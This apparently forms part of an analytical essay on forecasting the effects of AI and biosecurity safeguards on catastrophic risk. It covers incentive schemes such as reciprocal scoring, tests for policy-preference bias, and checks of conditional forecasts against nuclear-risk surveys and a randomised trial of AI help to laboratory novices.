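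Chen and colleagues propose another method, which needs no lottery. A decision maker asks one expert for a recommendation and pays her a share of the result. For example, a legislature might promise an adviser $100,000 if no epidemic starts in 2030. If she thinks a law would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, getting it passed is worth $850 to her, whereas a Brier score paid at $100,000 per point would give her an incentive of only $7 to forecast honestly. The method's incentive is far stronger for rare events because it grows with the difference in risk and not with its square. However, the legislature learns only which option the adviser prefers, not how much risk it removes, and the method works with only one expert. It could suit an agency choosing between two safeguards of similar cost, but it can't replace a survey.

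### Paying for a stand-in

Test orders are a proxy, an outcome that people can observe soon and that is correlated with the one that matters. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) builds a payment scheme on this idea. The decision-maker holds private evidence about the options. Forecasters predict that evidence, she pays them according to their accuracy, and then she picks the option that looks best. Because the payments don't depend on her choice, she never has to take a bad option to keep forecasters honest. Her evidence serves as the proxy, so she must be able to verify it, and it must be correlated with how good the options really are.

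They tested the scheme with simulated agents choosing between two options, where each agent's evidence pointed to the right option two-thirds of the time. The agents learned to do about as well as a statistical model that had everyone's evidence. But the simulated decision-maker also had to learn how to turn the forecasts into a choice, which she did by seeing the outcomes of many decisions. There will be no such series of outcomes for epidemics. Someone would have to say how much the risk of an epidemic falls when the share of test orders that get through drops from 30% to 10%, and no proxy can settle that. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe proxies for long-run outcomes as elusive in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022).

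Paying for accurate forecasts of proxies is still worthwhile when researchers split a risk into steps. The randomised trial of novices in the laboratory that Parry and colleagues studied is a good example of such a step because it resolved quickly. Researchers could pay for accuracy on steps like that one and ask for forecasts of the other steps without payment. A forecaster who wants to make a safeguard look good will then have to skew the unpaid forecasts, which critics will know to check.

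### Forecasters with a stake in the policy

Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies forecasters who, like the campaigner, have a stake in the decision their forecast informs. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it. Suppose the kickback is $50, the mayor rents the hall if the forecast chance of rain is above 50%, and she pays the forecaster $1,000 per point of Brier score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 45% but reports 51% loses $3.60 on average from the score payment and gains $50 from the kickback.

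In Boutilier's solution, the mayor pays the ordinary score minus whatever the forecaster gains from her decision. If she rents the hall, she deducts $50. Either way, the forecaster ends up with just the score, so an honest forecast is again the best strategy. Boutilier proves that every proper payment to an interested expert must be an ordinary proper score minus the expert's gain from the decision. The mayor doesn't have to reveal her 50% threshold, as long as the forecaster trusts her to make the deduction.

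The mayor does need to know the size of the kickback. Boutilier shows that if she knows each of the forecaster's gains to within $10, and estimates them all in the same way, the forecaster can't gain more than $10 by lying. At $1,000 per point of score, this limits the distortion to ten percentage points. That may be tolerable for rain, but it is eight times the entire risk in the epidemic question. Limiting the distortion to a tenth of a percentage point would take a prize of $10 million per point of score, even if the question were sure to resolve.

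This method is unlikely to be used for AI safeguards. Nobody can put a dollar value on what a law means to someone who has campaigned for it for years, let alone get it right to within $10, and few experts would accept a deduction because their side won. Boutilier finds that guaranteeing experts' willing participation can require paying them as much as the difference in value, to them, between their most and least favoured decisions. As Chen and colleagues note, his model also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. That is true of the mayor's choice of venue, which doesn't change the weather, but not of a screening law, which is meant to change the chance of an epidemic.

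His advice on whom to ask is more practical. He recommends experts whose interests match the decision-maker's or are small compared with hers. A researcher can follow this without a payment formula by asking forecasters to declare jobs, grants and campaigns that depend on the policy. This favours superforecasters over many biosecurity specialists, who know more about the subject.

### Predicting another group's answer

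In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose rewarding forecasters without using the outcome. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to work hard and answer honestly, her best guess at their median is her own best estimate of the truth. The organiser can pay everyone as soon as the forecasts are in, even if the question never resolves, so reciprocal scoring is the only method here that fits the snowstorm question as written.

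Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other may agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, with a prize if all three match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is stable, since anyone who departs from it loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the game always does the modelling, and expect anyone who does it to reach the same answer, only 500 million is stable. So the method depends on having some conscientious forecasters and on everyone knowing they are taking part.

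In their first test, they randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to one of three conditions and asked ten questions about the end of June 2021, covering subjects such as Covid-19 cases, the stock market and the temperature in Sydney. One group competed for $100 prizes for being closest to the actual outcomes, another for being closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a random draw. On the main measure, the two competing groups were equally accurate, and both beat the control group by about a fifth of a standard deviation. On a measure that also covered participants' ranges of uncertainty, the group rewarded for matching actual outcomes did slightly better. The experiment shows that rewarding people for matching a good panel can motivate them about as well as rewarding them for matching reality, but it used short-range questions with plenty of data and didn't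 test whether the panel would be right about a rare disaster.

The second test is much closer to the problem of safeguards. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks predicting how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year, first with no new policy and then under each of 11 policies and two bundles of policies. The organisers told them to assume that each policy took effect immediately with all else equal, and paid them according to the squared distance between their forecasts and the other team's median. The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. With the teams pooled, the median forecaster expected a strict three-week stay-at-home order to save 27,500 lives in 2020, a federal mask mandate 20,750, and a $20 billion vaccine prize none. The best bundle combined the stay-at-home order, the mandate and free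 masks. The forecasters estimated that it would save 48,000 lives, fewer than the 64,750 they expected from the three policies separately, so they had allowed for overlap. A legislator comparing DNA screening with protections on AI models would want forecasters to do the same.

The teams' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both could read the same epidemiological models and news stories. They also agreed on a baseline of about 280,000 deaths in 2020, but the actual figure was just under 379,000, an error twice the size of the effect they forecast for the best bundle. A wrong baseline makes the estimates of lives saved less accurate, though the ranking of policies may still be right. Nobody can check the policies' effects directly, but Karger and colleagues compared the forecasts with later research. Studies agreed that bans on large gatherings did little, and they found weak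 evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. Four forecasters said one reason was that the other group might be biased in a particular direction.

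The method's main weakness is that it doesn't penalise a preference that both groups share, and if people know about the preference, the payments reward it. Suppose everyone in both groups favours DNA screening, and each privately thinks it would cut the risk by 30% but expects the rest to say 60%. Anyone who reports 30% loses money. The same problem arises with a shared mistake, such as treating a law's passage as evidence of a competent government. Karger and colleagues rely on choosing forecasters with a record of good calibration, whose political leanings are hard to guess. This defence is reasonable for a panel of superforecasters but poor for a panel of people who met at workshops on AI and biosecurity. A researcher who wants the specialists' knowledge should therefore score them against an outside panel, not against each other.

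Karger and colleagues also describe a variant for questions about China policy, in which forecasters predict how each of four schools of thought will answer. For AI safeguards, a researcher could pay people to predict the median answer of specialists who support a law and, separately, the median answer of specialists who oppose it. Forecasters would have to understand both cases to do well, but the researcher could not tell from their scores which side is right.

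The payment rule has to change for small probabilities. The Covid-19 teams forecast deaths in the hundreds of thousands, where squared distances are large. But reporting 0.4% when the other group's median is 1.25% lowers the score by the same 0.00007 as before. Because the organiser is comparing a forecast with another probability rather than with a yes-or-no outcome, she can measure the distance as a ratio. The penalty for reporting a third of the median is then the same whether the median is 1% or 30%, and she can set a meaningful prize without risking millions.

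Secret information is a harder problem for reciprocal scoring, because forecasters are rewarded for ignoring anything the other group doesn't know. Karger and colleagues argue that large teams leave few secrets: if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But no outsider can find an AI company's confidential test results, however large the team. An employee who has seen a safeguard fail in testing would get the best score by forecasting as if she hadn't. Reciprocal scoring is therefore better suited to DNA screening, where most of the evidence is public, than to the protections that companies build into their own models.

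## Telling forecasts of effect from policy preferences

Payments for accuracy can't remove a preference that a whole panel shares, so researchers need a way to detect one in the answers. This is hard because people usually want the policies they think will work. Suppose an expert campaigns for DNA screening and forecasts that it would halve the risk of an epidemic. Her forecast may have led her to campaign, or her campaigning may have influenced her forecast, and researchers can't tell which from the number alone.

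### How a preference gets into a forecast

Some forecasters overstate a safeguard's effect on purpose. An expert who believes screening would cut the risk by 20% might report 60% because she expects legislators to read the median forecast. She might give her real estimate if she had enough to gain from accuracy or if she thought no legislator would see her answer.

A forecaster who badly wants a safeguard to work notices the evidence that it will and doubts the evidence that it won't. Rewarding her for honesty does not correct this wishful thinking, because she already reports what she believes.

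Forecasters asked how much a policy would reduce risk can also end up judging whether it is good. Estimating how much screening would reduce the chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people might take hours, while deciding whether screening is a good policy takes seconds. A forecaster who firmly supports screening can easily conclude that it would cut the risk by about half, even with no stake in the policy. One sign of this would be an estimate that stays the same when the researcher changes the outcome. Screening commercial orders should do much less to stop a state laboratory that makes its own DNA than to stop a lone attacker, so a forecaster who estimates a 50% cut in risk from both has probably rated the policy instead of estimating its effect.

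Taking the median of experts' forecasts limits the effect of a few exaggerated answers, but it doesn't correct a bias that all the experts share. Suppose 41 experts honestly expect a law to cut the risk by 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 40%, so the median is 20%. If five of those who expected less than 20% report 90% instead, the median rises only to 25%. If the five already expected more than 20%, the median stays at 20%. But if all 41 inflate their estimates by half, the median becomes 30%.

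### Experiments on motivated forecasts

The closest experiment to a conditional forecast of a policy's effect is reported in *Motivated Forecasts* (Marino Fages, 2024). In the week before Argentina's 2023 presidential election, Marino Fages asked 1,162 students and alumni of a public university to forecast the economy under each of the three main candidates. Supporters of every candidate expected lower inflation, lower unemployment and a stronger peso if their own candidate won. All participants could win one of thirty $100 prizes. A random half earned extra chances for accurate economic forecasts, and the other half for accurate forecasts of unrelated matters such as football results.

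Without payment for accuracy, the average gap between a person's forecasts of the black-market dollar price under their most and least favoured candidates was about 471 pesos. Payment narrowed it by about 110 pesos, or 23%. The gaps for inflation and unemployment also shrank, but by amounts that could be chance. Paid participants mostly made more favourable forecasts for opposing candidates, and did not make less favourable ones for their own. Giving people the correct current figures did not narrow the gaps, so ignorance of the economy was not the main cause.

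The 23% reduction leaves about three-quarters of the gap unexplained. Much of the rest may be honest disagreement, since one candidate proposed to "blow up" the central bank and another was the sitting economy minister. The 23% is best seen as a minimum for the share of the gap that came from preference, because a few extra lottery tickets would not correct a bias in what people sincerely believed.

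Payments had a larger effect on questions of fact. According to the blog post *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, the political scientists Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber found in two experiments that paying people for correct answers reduced the differences between Democrats and Republicans by about 55% and 60% on average. They also warned that payment does little to stop partisan cheerleading by people who are unsure of the answer, because they have little to gain by stopping. Nearly everyone is unsure about the risk of an AI-enabled epidemic, so payment may do little to stop cheerleading on that question.

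Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, separated bias from honest disagreement by assigning preferences at random. Participants saw the price history of a financial asset and predicted its later price, with a bonus for accuracy. Some also received an award that grew with the price, and others an award that shrank as the price rose. Those who gained from high prices predicted significantly higher ones, although predicting lower prices would have insured them against a low award. The bias did not depend on the size of the accuracy bonus, as one would expect if participants believed their predictions. It was also smaller for charts that left less room for doubt. Forecasts of catastrophes leave much room for doubt, so they are probably more vulnerable to this bias than forecasts of prices.

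Professional training does not remove the problem. The economist Aeimit Lakdawala reports that professional forecasters show a partisan bias when they predict economic growth, and traces it to their different views on how well tax policies work. Republican forecasters became more optimistic when tax cuts were in the news. These people have careers that depend on accuracy, and their disagreement is about a policy's effect, as it would be with AI safeguards. (Some may have become Republicans because they think tax cuts work, so party may not be the cause of the belief.)

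Experts who share a bias can still rank safeguards correctly. Forsythe et al. (1999) studied traders in election and laboratory markets who overestimated the probability of events they preferred. In the laboratory markets, relative prices were still close to what theory predicted, which implies that the traders had inflated every price by about the same proportion. If experts did the same with three safeguards that cut the risk by 10%, 20% and 30%, they might report 15%, 30% and 45%. A legislator using these forecasts would still pick the most effective safeguard, but would overestimate its benefit when deciding whether it is worth the cost.

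### Can one person push the number?

Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested whether traders distort prices when prices determine a decision. They told online participants how many of the 100 balls in each of two urns were black, either 32 or 68. Participants then traded on the chance of drawing a black ball from each urn. In one version, the experimenters drew from the urn with the higher price and cancelled trades on the other, so a trader could profit by pushing down the better urn's price. Participants did this only when they traded alone, could move the price far enough, and knew that the decision would closely follow it.

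This is reassuring about traders who want to make money from the market, but these participants had no reason to care which urn the experimenters chose. Campaigners care a great deal about which policy a government chooses. Teschner and colleagues describe the evidence on people with an outside stake as mixed. In some earlier studies manipulators failed to distort prices, while in others they succeeded and misled observers. In a survey, unlike a market, nobody can profit by correcting an exaggerated answer, so the exaggeration remains.

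In the experiment reported in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers who suspected manipulation made too little use of the information in market prices and chose worse policies, even when there were no manipulators. A legislator who suspects that biosecurity experts are lobbying through their forecasts may likewise ignore honest forecasts. Testing whether policy preferences have influenced forecasts is therefore useful even if the tests find no such influence.

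### A survey that asked for both

The most useful evidence from experts is the 2024 nuclear survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network. Williams and colleagues asked the same people to estimate the effects of policies and to give their preferences among them. They emailed 514 specialists and also advertised through professional organisations. To get a range of opinions, they asked people to nominate two others who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree. Of the 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, 109 and 39 respectively went on to the second questionnaire, which covered policies.

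Everyone in the second round assessed six general policies and three that concerned one region, such as the Korean Peninsula. They forecast how each policy itself would change the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, leaving aside what its adoption would signal. Separately, they ranked their nine policies by how much they wanted each one implemented.

The six general policies were:

- a secure crisis communications network that links the leaders of all nuclear-armed states;
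- "failsafe" reviews, in which each of those states looks for ways its own weapons could be launched by accident or mistake;
- a joint framework for assessing the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, with a moratorium on high-risk uses;
- ratification of the treaty that bans nuclear tests;
- a treaty to stop making new uranium and plutonium for weapons;
- an end to the US president's sole authority to launch.

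The table gives the median relative risk and the mean rank out of nine, where 1 is the most wanted:

| Policy | Experts: relative risk | Experts: mean rank | Superforecasters: relative risk | Superforecasters: mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications | 0.75 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 3.0 |
| Failsafe reviews | 0.80 | 3.8 | 0.90 | 3.7 |
| AI risk assessment | 0.80 | 4.6 | 0.93 | 4.7 |
| Test-ban treaty | 0.90 | 4.3 | 0.95 | 4.7 |
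| Ending sole launch authority | 0.90 | 6.7 | 0.97 | 6.0 |
| Fissile material treaty | 0.91 | 5.2 | 0.97 | 4.9 |

The two orders are similar for both groups. The superforecasters' two orders match exactly, apart from ties. The experts' two orders have a rank correlation of about 0.77, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The similarity between the two orders doesn't help us tell whether the experts' preferences biased their forecasts. Experts who gave the largest effects to the policies they already liked would produce this pattern, but so would honest experts, because all six policies are meant to prevent nuclear war and a sensible person wants the ones that do it best. Some of the agreement may also come from a wish to be consistent, since someone who has forecast that a network would cut the risk by a quarter will hesitate to rank it eighth.

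### Where the two orders part

Cases where people want a policy more or less than its forecast effect would justify are more informative. Experts ranked the test-ban treaty slightly above AI risk assessment, although they expected the treaty to reduce the risk by half as much, and 39% of them thought it would not change the risk at all. The difference in mean rank is only about 0.3 on a nine-place scale, and individual ranks varied so widely that it could easily be due to chance. If it is real, the experts seem to favour the treaty for other reasons without letting this affect their forecasts.

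Experts expected the test-ban treaty and ending sole launch authority to cut the risk by 10% each, yet they ranked ending sole authority more than two places lower, a gap too large to be chance. About 8% of experts thought that ending it would raise the risk, because it could slow the response to an attack or make American threats less credible. This minority can't explain the low rank, because even if all of them had put the policy last, the other experts' average rank for it would still have been about 6.4.

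A second ranking confirms that something else was involved. Williams and colleagues also asked where a non-profit should spend $500 million to get a policy adopted, considering the policy's effect, its chance of adoption and the difference the money would make. The median expert thought the money would raise the chance of ending sole authority from 10% to 20%. Ten extra points of probability, each worth a 10% cut, come to an expected cut of about 1%. The same sum for the test-ban treaty, whose chance would rise from 6.5% to 10%, gives 0.35%. By their own forecasts, the experts should have preferred to spend money on ending sole authority, but they ranked it last of the six, at 6.3, against 4.7 for the treaty. (This multiplies medians from different questions, so it is rough.)

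Experts therefore seem to have thought that ending sole authority would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but disliked it for other reasons. This counts against the strong form of the sceptic's view, in which forecasts merely restate preferences. The survey can't rule out a weaker form, in which preferences influence forecasts, because the experts might have forecast a 20% cut if they had liked the policy.

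A later summary, the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, reports that respondents considered sole authority and a promise not to use nuclear weapons first relatively unimportant, although both are widely discussed. If forecasters simply gave more weight to causes they had heard a lot about, they should have rated these two higher.

### Ideology, employers and experience

If preferences drive forecasts, people with different outlooks should expect different effects. Williams and colleagues asked participants whether they thought nuclear deterrence was inherently fragile or could be robust. They then averaged each person's relative risks for the general policies, leaving out sole authority because some participants thought ending it would increase the risk. The median was 0.80 for experts who considered deterrence fragile and 0.78 for those who considered it robust, a difference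 that could easily be due to chance.

Superforecasters who thought deterrence was fragile ranked the crisis network higher than those who thought it was robust (mean rank 1.7 against 3.5). But their median relative risk across the five policies was 0.90, against 0.85 for the other group, so they did not expect policies in general to achieve more. The group is small, this is one of several comparisons, and an average over five policies could hide a difference on the network itself. Still, we should expect this result if superforecasters separate their forecasts of effect from their policy preferences.

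The experts' type of employer made no clear difference to the effects they expected from policies either. Those at advocacy organisations tended to forecast a higher risk of catastrophe than others, and those affiliated with government a lower one, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Advocates have the most obvious reason to overstate what policies can do, so the lack of a pattern in their effect forecasts is mildly reassuring. The reassurance is limited because academics and think-tank staff, who made up most of the sample, often have favourite policies too.

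Experts with more years in the field expected smaller effects from the same five policies. They may have seen many treaties and hotlines disappoint, which would make their forecasts the better ones, or they may have become cynical or be less attached to newer ideas. Superforecasters, most of whom have no career in nuclear policy, also expected smaller effects than the experts did, with a median average of 0.82 against 0.75. The two most detached groups were therefore the more sceptical. This would happen if enthusiasm inflated the other answers, but also if newcomers were less informed and superforecasters were habitually cautious.

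### Tests that could separate the two readings

Better tests would change how much people like a policy without changing what it does, or the reverse.

The researcher can include a **placebo policy**, a popular measure that can't plausibly affect the outcome. For example, they might ask how much a law requiring labels on AI-generated political adverts would reduce the risk of an engineered epidemic. If the law's supporters report a 10% cut and its opponents report none, the supporters' liking for the law has probably influenced their answers. The difference between the two groups matters more than the size of the cut, because some people are reluctant to write exactly zero. The question also needs the snowstorm or similar wording, so that forecasters don't count what they infer from the law's passage as an effect of the law.

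People can like a policy for reasons unrelated to its effect on risk. To test whether this changes their forecasts, a researcher can describe the same DNA screening bill to everyone and tell a random half that it also funds research on childhood cancer. This rider makes the bill more attractive but should not change the chance of an epidemic. If the median forecast is that the bill cuts the risk by 30% with the rider and 20% without it, liking the bill has added ten percentage points. This applies Mayraz's method to a law, and it is probably the cleanest test because the extra reason to like the bill is assigned at random.

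This design needs many forecasters. The middle half of experts in the nuclear survey gave the crisis network a relative risk between 0.49 and 0.90. If answers about screening varied as much, a researcher would need roughly 140 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. If she split the biorisk study's 68 forecasters in two, she could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. She would need fewer people if each of them assessed several bills, with riders attached to some at random, because each person's general optimism would then largely cancel out.

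**Panels with opposed preferences.** The researcher recruits people who favour a safeguard and people who oppose it, and compares their forecasts. If the two panels agree on the effect, preferences are probably not driving the forecasts. If they disagree, she learns less, since people may oppose a safeguard because they think it won't work. The nominations in the nuclear survey were a step towards this design. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) went further in three workshops held in 2024, which brought together specialists with a range of views on escalation and on the best policy response. Participants discussed the scenarios without announcing their estimates, which kept confident colleagues from swaying the others' numbers.

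The choice of policies matters as much as the choice of panelists. Williams and colleagues concede that their list leaned towards "dove"-ish measures, although some experts think that larger arsenals would make nuclear war less likely. If most panelists like most of the policies, their preferences vary too little to study. An AI survey that covered only restrictions would have the same weakness, so a survey should also include something that opponents of restrictions want, such as public funding for defences built on open-weight models.

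Researchers can randomly assign half of the forecasters to rank the safeguards by preference before forecasting their effects, and the other half to rank them afterwards. If the preference ranking matches the ranking by forecast effect more closely among those who ranked first, thinking about preferences has changed the forecasts. The test takes little effort, but it detects only bias that the questionnaire creates. It misses the bias of long-time campaigners, who will give the same inflated forecasts in either order.

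Participants in the nuclear survey wrote a median of about 3,800 words each if they were experts and 4,900 if they were superforecasters. A researcher could remove the forecasts from such texts and ask independent graders, who should hold mixed views on the policy, what reduction in risk the arguments support. If a participant forecast a 60% reduction and the graders estimated 15%, the forecast was probably based on something other than the stated reasons. This test would identify people who answered the easier question of whether the policy is good, but it would miss a skilled advocate whose arguments were as inflated as her forecast.

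### What researchers have tried on AI safeguards

Researchers have hardly used these tests on AI safeguards. The closest case is the AI measure in the nuclear survey, because the same people estimated its causal effect and stated their preference for it, but it concerns AI in nuclear command systems, not the protections on chatbots. The results show that a policy can place differently on effect and on preference. Experts placed the AI measure level with failsafe reviews on effect, nearly a full place below them on preference, and almost level with them when ranking the policies for funding.

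The Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the biorisk study reports forecasts from experts and superforecasters, but no preference ranking, placebo policy or random order. The superforecasters gave similar answers to the experts, which is some reassurance that the experts weren't just expressing policy preferences, though both groups could have read the same arguments for safeguards. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts read each other's reasons, but not to judge whether those reasons supported the numbers.

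Researchers could add random order and a preference ranking to the next survey with almost no extra work, and blind grading needs only the written reasons that many forecasters already supply. The rider test is harder because few people specialize in both AI and biosecurity, and each can see only one version of a bill. Researchers could try it first on superforecasters and on AI models, which can answer any number of versions. They could use any bias in the models' answers to choose which riders and safeguards to test on people, though it would not prove that experts share the bias.

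## Checking conditional answers against later evidence

A forecaster with no stake in a policy can still get its effect wrong, and agreement with colleagues won't reveal the mistake. In the Covid-19 test of reciprocal scoring, both teams underestimated baseline deaths by almost 100,000. Nobody can score a forecast of an epidemic that hasn't happened, but researchers can still find some errors in it, most easily errors of arithmetic.

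### Whether one person's numbers fit together

Suppose a forecaster says that a screening law has a 60% chance of passing, and that the risk of an epidemic is 0.4% if it passes and 1.2% if it doesn't. She has then committed herself to an unconditional forecast:

0.6 × 0.4% + 0.4 × 1.2% = 0.72%

If she has also given an unconditional forecast of 1.0%, at least one of her four numbers is wrong, but the arithmetic alone can't identify which. If she keeps the three risk figures, the law's chance of passing must be 25%. If she changes only the risk with the law, it must be 0.87%, which means the law cuts the risk by 28%, not 67%. A researcher should therefore show her the conflict and ask which number she believes least. Checking her answers against the nuclear survey's rule, that the unconditional forecast must lie between the two conditional ones, would not have revealed this error, because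 1.0% lies between 0.4% and 1.2%.

Readers of a published study can usually apply only the weaker rule that the unconditional forecast must lie between the two conditional forecasts. This rule also holds for the median forecasts if every forecaster is consistent and thinks the law would not raise the risk. The exact equation need not hold for medians, and rounding can break it even for one person's forecasts.

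Passing the check proves little. If a forecaster puts the overall risk at 1% and the chance of the law at 20%, all of these answers are consistent:

| Risk without the law | Risk with the law | Implied cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 1.05% | 0.8% | 24% |
| 1.10% | 0.6% | 45% |
| 1.20% | 0.2% | 83% |
| 1.25% | 0.0% | 100% |

When a law is unlikely to pass, the risk without it has to be close to the overall risk, but the risk with it can be almost anything. The check is therefore weakest for ambitious safeguards that few people expect governments to adopt.

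Correct answers to a causal question can fail the check. In the earlier example of 10,000 countries, where competent governments are more likely to adopt screening, half the countries adopt it and the overall risk is 0.93%. The plain conditional forecasts, 0.56% and 1.30%, average to 0.93%, but the causal forecasts, 0.8% and 1.0%, average to 0.90%. The 0.03-point gap arises because screening would reduce risk by 0.3 points in badly governed countries and 0.1 points in well-governed ones, and the badly governed countries tend not to adopt it.

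The gap equals the covariance, across possible worlds, between the chance of adoption and the safeguard's effect in percentage points. If screening removed 0.2 points of risk in every country, the causal forecasts would pass the check exactly, even though competent governments would still adopt screening more often and the plain forecasts would still exaggerate its effect. So a pass doesn't show that a forecaster ignored the causal instruction either. The gap can also be large. Suppose half of countries adopt a law that halves their 1% risk, and the other half refuse the law, which would raise their risk from 1% to 1.5%. The average risk is then 0.75%, but it would be 1% if every country had the law or if none did.

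Philosophers draw a related grammatical distinction between indicative and subjunctive suppositions, as *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson) does. In the standard example, "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is almost certainly true, while "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is doubtful. The averaging rule applies to indicative suppositions, so researchers should run the check on the plain answers, not the causal ones.

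### Forecasts before and after a laboratory trial

A forecaster can be consistent and still be wrong about how she would react to news. The randomised trial of AI help in the laboratory, mentioned earlier for the superforecasters' better predictions, offers a chance to check for this error. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt the kind of work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, with the models' safety classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests) switched off. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

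Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Group of novices | Median forecast of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | 27% | 5.2% |

The forecasts were far too high for both success rates, but it is less clear that they were too high for AI's effect. Only four people in the AI group and five in the other group completed the tasks. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, concedes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could change the result. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The median forecasts imply a ratio of 2.25, which is inside that interval.

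Hong and colleagues also pooled the evidence from all the tasks, which suggests that AI raised the chance of completing the three core ones by a factor of about 1.3, though the interval again includes no effect. The virologists' forecasts of both success rates were the least accurate, but their medians of 30% without AI and 40% with it also imply a factor of roughly 1.3. The superforecasters' medians of 8% and 16% imply a factor of roughly two. Measured in percentage points, the superforecasters were slightly closer, with a gap of 8 points against the virologists' 10. Safeguard questions require accuracy about how much an intervention changes an outcome, which is a different skill from accuracy about how often the outcome happens.

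The forecasters had also estimated the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

For comparison, the best available figures on what people said they would do come from Parry and colleagues, who asked forecasters to imagine that someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models.

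| Success of the AI group in the imagined trial | Median risk of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

These answers imply that a result of 5% instead of 25% would lower the risk estimate by more than half. The median forecaster had actually expected 27%, saw 5.2%, and lowered their risk estimate by a third. Forecasters moved in the direction they had indicated, but apparently by less. The data don't support a firmer conclusion. A trial in 2026 would be better evidence about 2028 than one in 2025. The hypothetical 25% result also assumed that only 5% of the internet-only group succeeded, a much larger relative gap than forecasters had predicted. Finally, the estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and forecasters probably think in round numbers, so the one-third figure may be imprecise.

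The panel's medians don't fit together well. Before the trial, the median forecasts were 27% success and a 0.3% risk, though the hypothetical answers would suggest a risk of about 0.7%. Afterwards, the median forecasts were 7% success in a 2026 repeat and a 0.2% risk, which is below the lowest hypothetical answer. These are medians of different questions, so perhaps no individual forecaster was inconsistent. To find out, researchers would have to compare how each forecaster said they would respond to a result with how they actually responded to it. A survey taken before a trial makes this comparison easy.

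There are good reasons why many forecasters didn't change their estimates. If novices with AI accounted for only a tenth of a forecaster's 0.3%, learning that AI gave them no help at all would lower her estimate by 0.03 percentage points. The panel did cut its forecasts of novices' ability to complete a full virus-building procedure by much more. Some may also have doubted that the trial captured what AI can do. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that 40% of participants never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them troubleshoot, and that four new leading models came out while the trial was running.

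It is also unclear whether the trial caused the changes. Forecasters saw each other's forecasts as well as the results, and their estimates of outbreak risk ended up much closer together. The middle half of the estimates initially ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Someone at 0.005% who saw a median sixty times higher might well have raised her estimate whatever the trial found, and someone at 1% might have lowered hers. Of the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, six lowered their estimate, the same 40% as in the whole group. If surprise at the results had driven the revisions, the better predictors should have revised less often. But 15 is a small sample, and most of them had probably expected too much from AI as well.

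### A condition that came true

The virology condition from the 2025 biorisk study allows a comparison over a longer period. The median expert had put the 2028 risk at 1.5% if AI passed the virology test and 0.3% with nothing assumed, and AI passed it by April 2025. Parry and colleagues began their survey after Active Site contacted the institute that August, so the condition already held when their forecasters answered. Their starting median was 0.3%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less, below the earlier conditional forecast of 1.5%. The disappointing trial can't explain these lower forecasts, because the forecasters gave them before seeing its results.

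The two estimates came from different people, so comparing them is fair only if the two groups were alike. The later panel included 30 superforecasters among its 77 members, while the first study's 1.5% came from its experts. Superforecasters and experts gave similar answers in the first study, but their estimates of nuclear risk differed by a factor of five. The later panel might have said 0.06% if asked before AI passed the test, and raised its estimate fivefold by the time it was surveyed.

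The difference in outcomes, by contrast, should have raised the later figure. The later question counted any outbreak that killed 100,000 people or caused $1 trillion of damage, and a broader outcome can't be less likely than a narrower one.

New information probably matters more. Seeing AI pass so early may have led some experts to trust the test less. Other forecasters may not have heard that AI had passed and so had nothing to react to.

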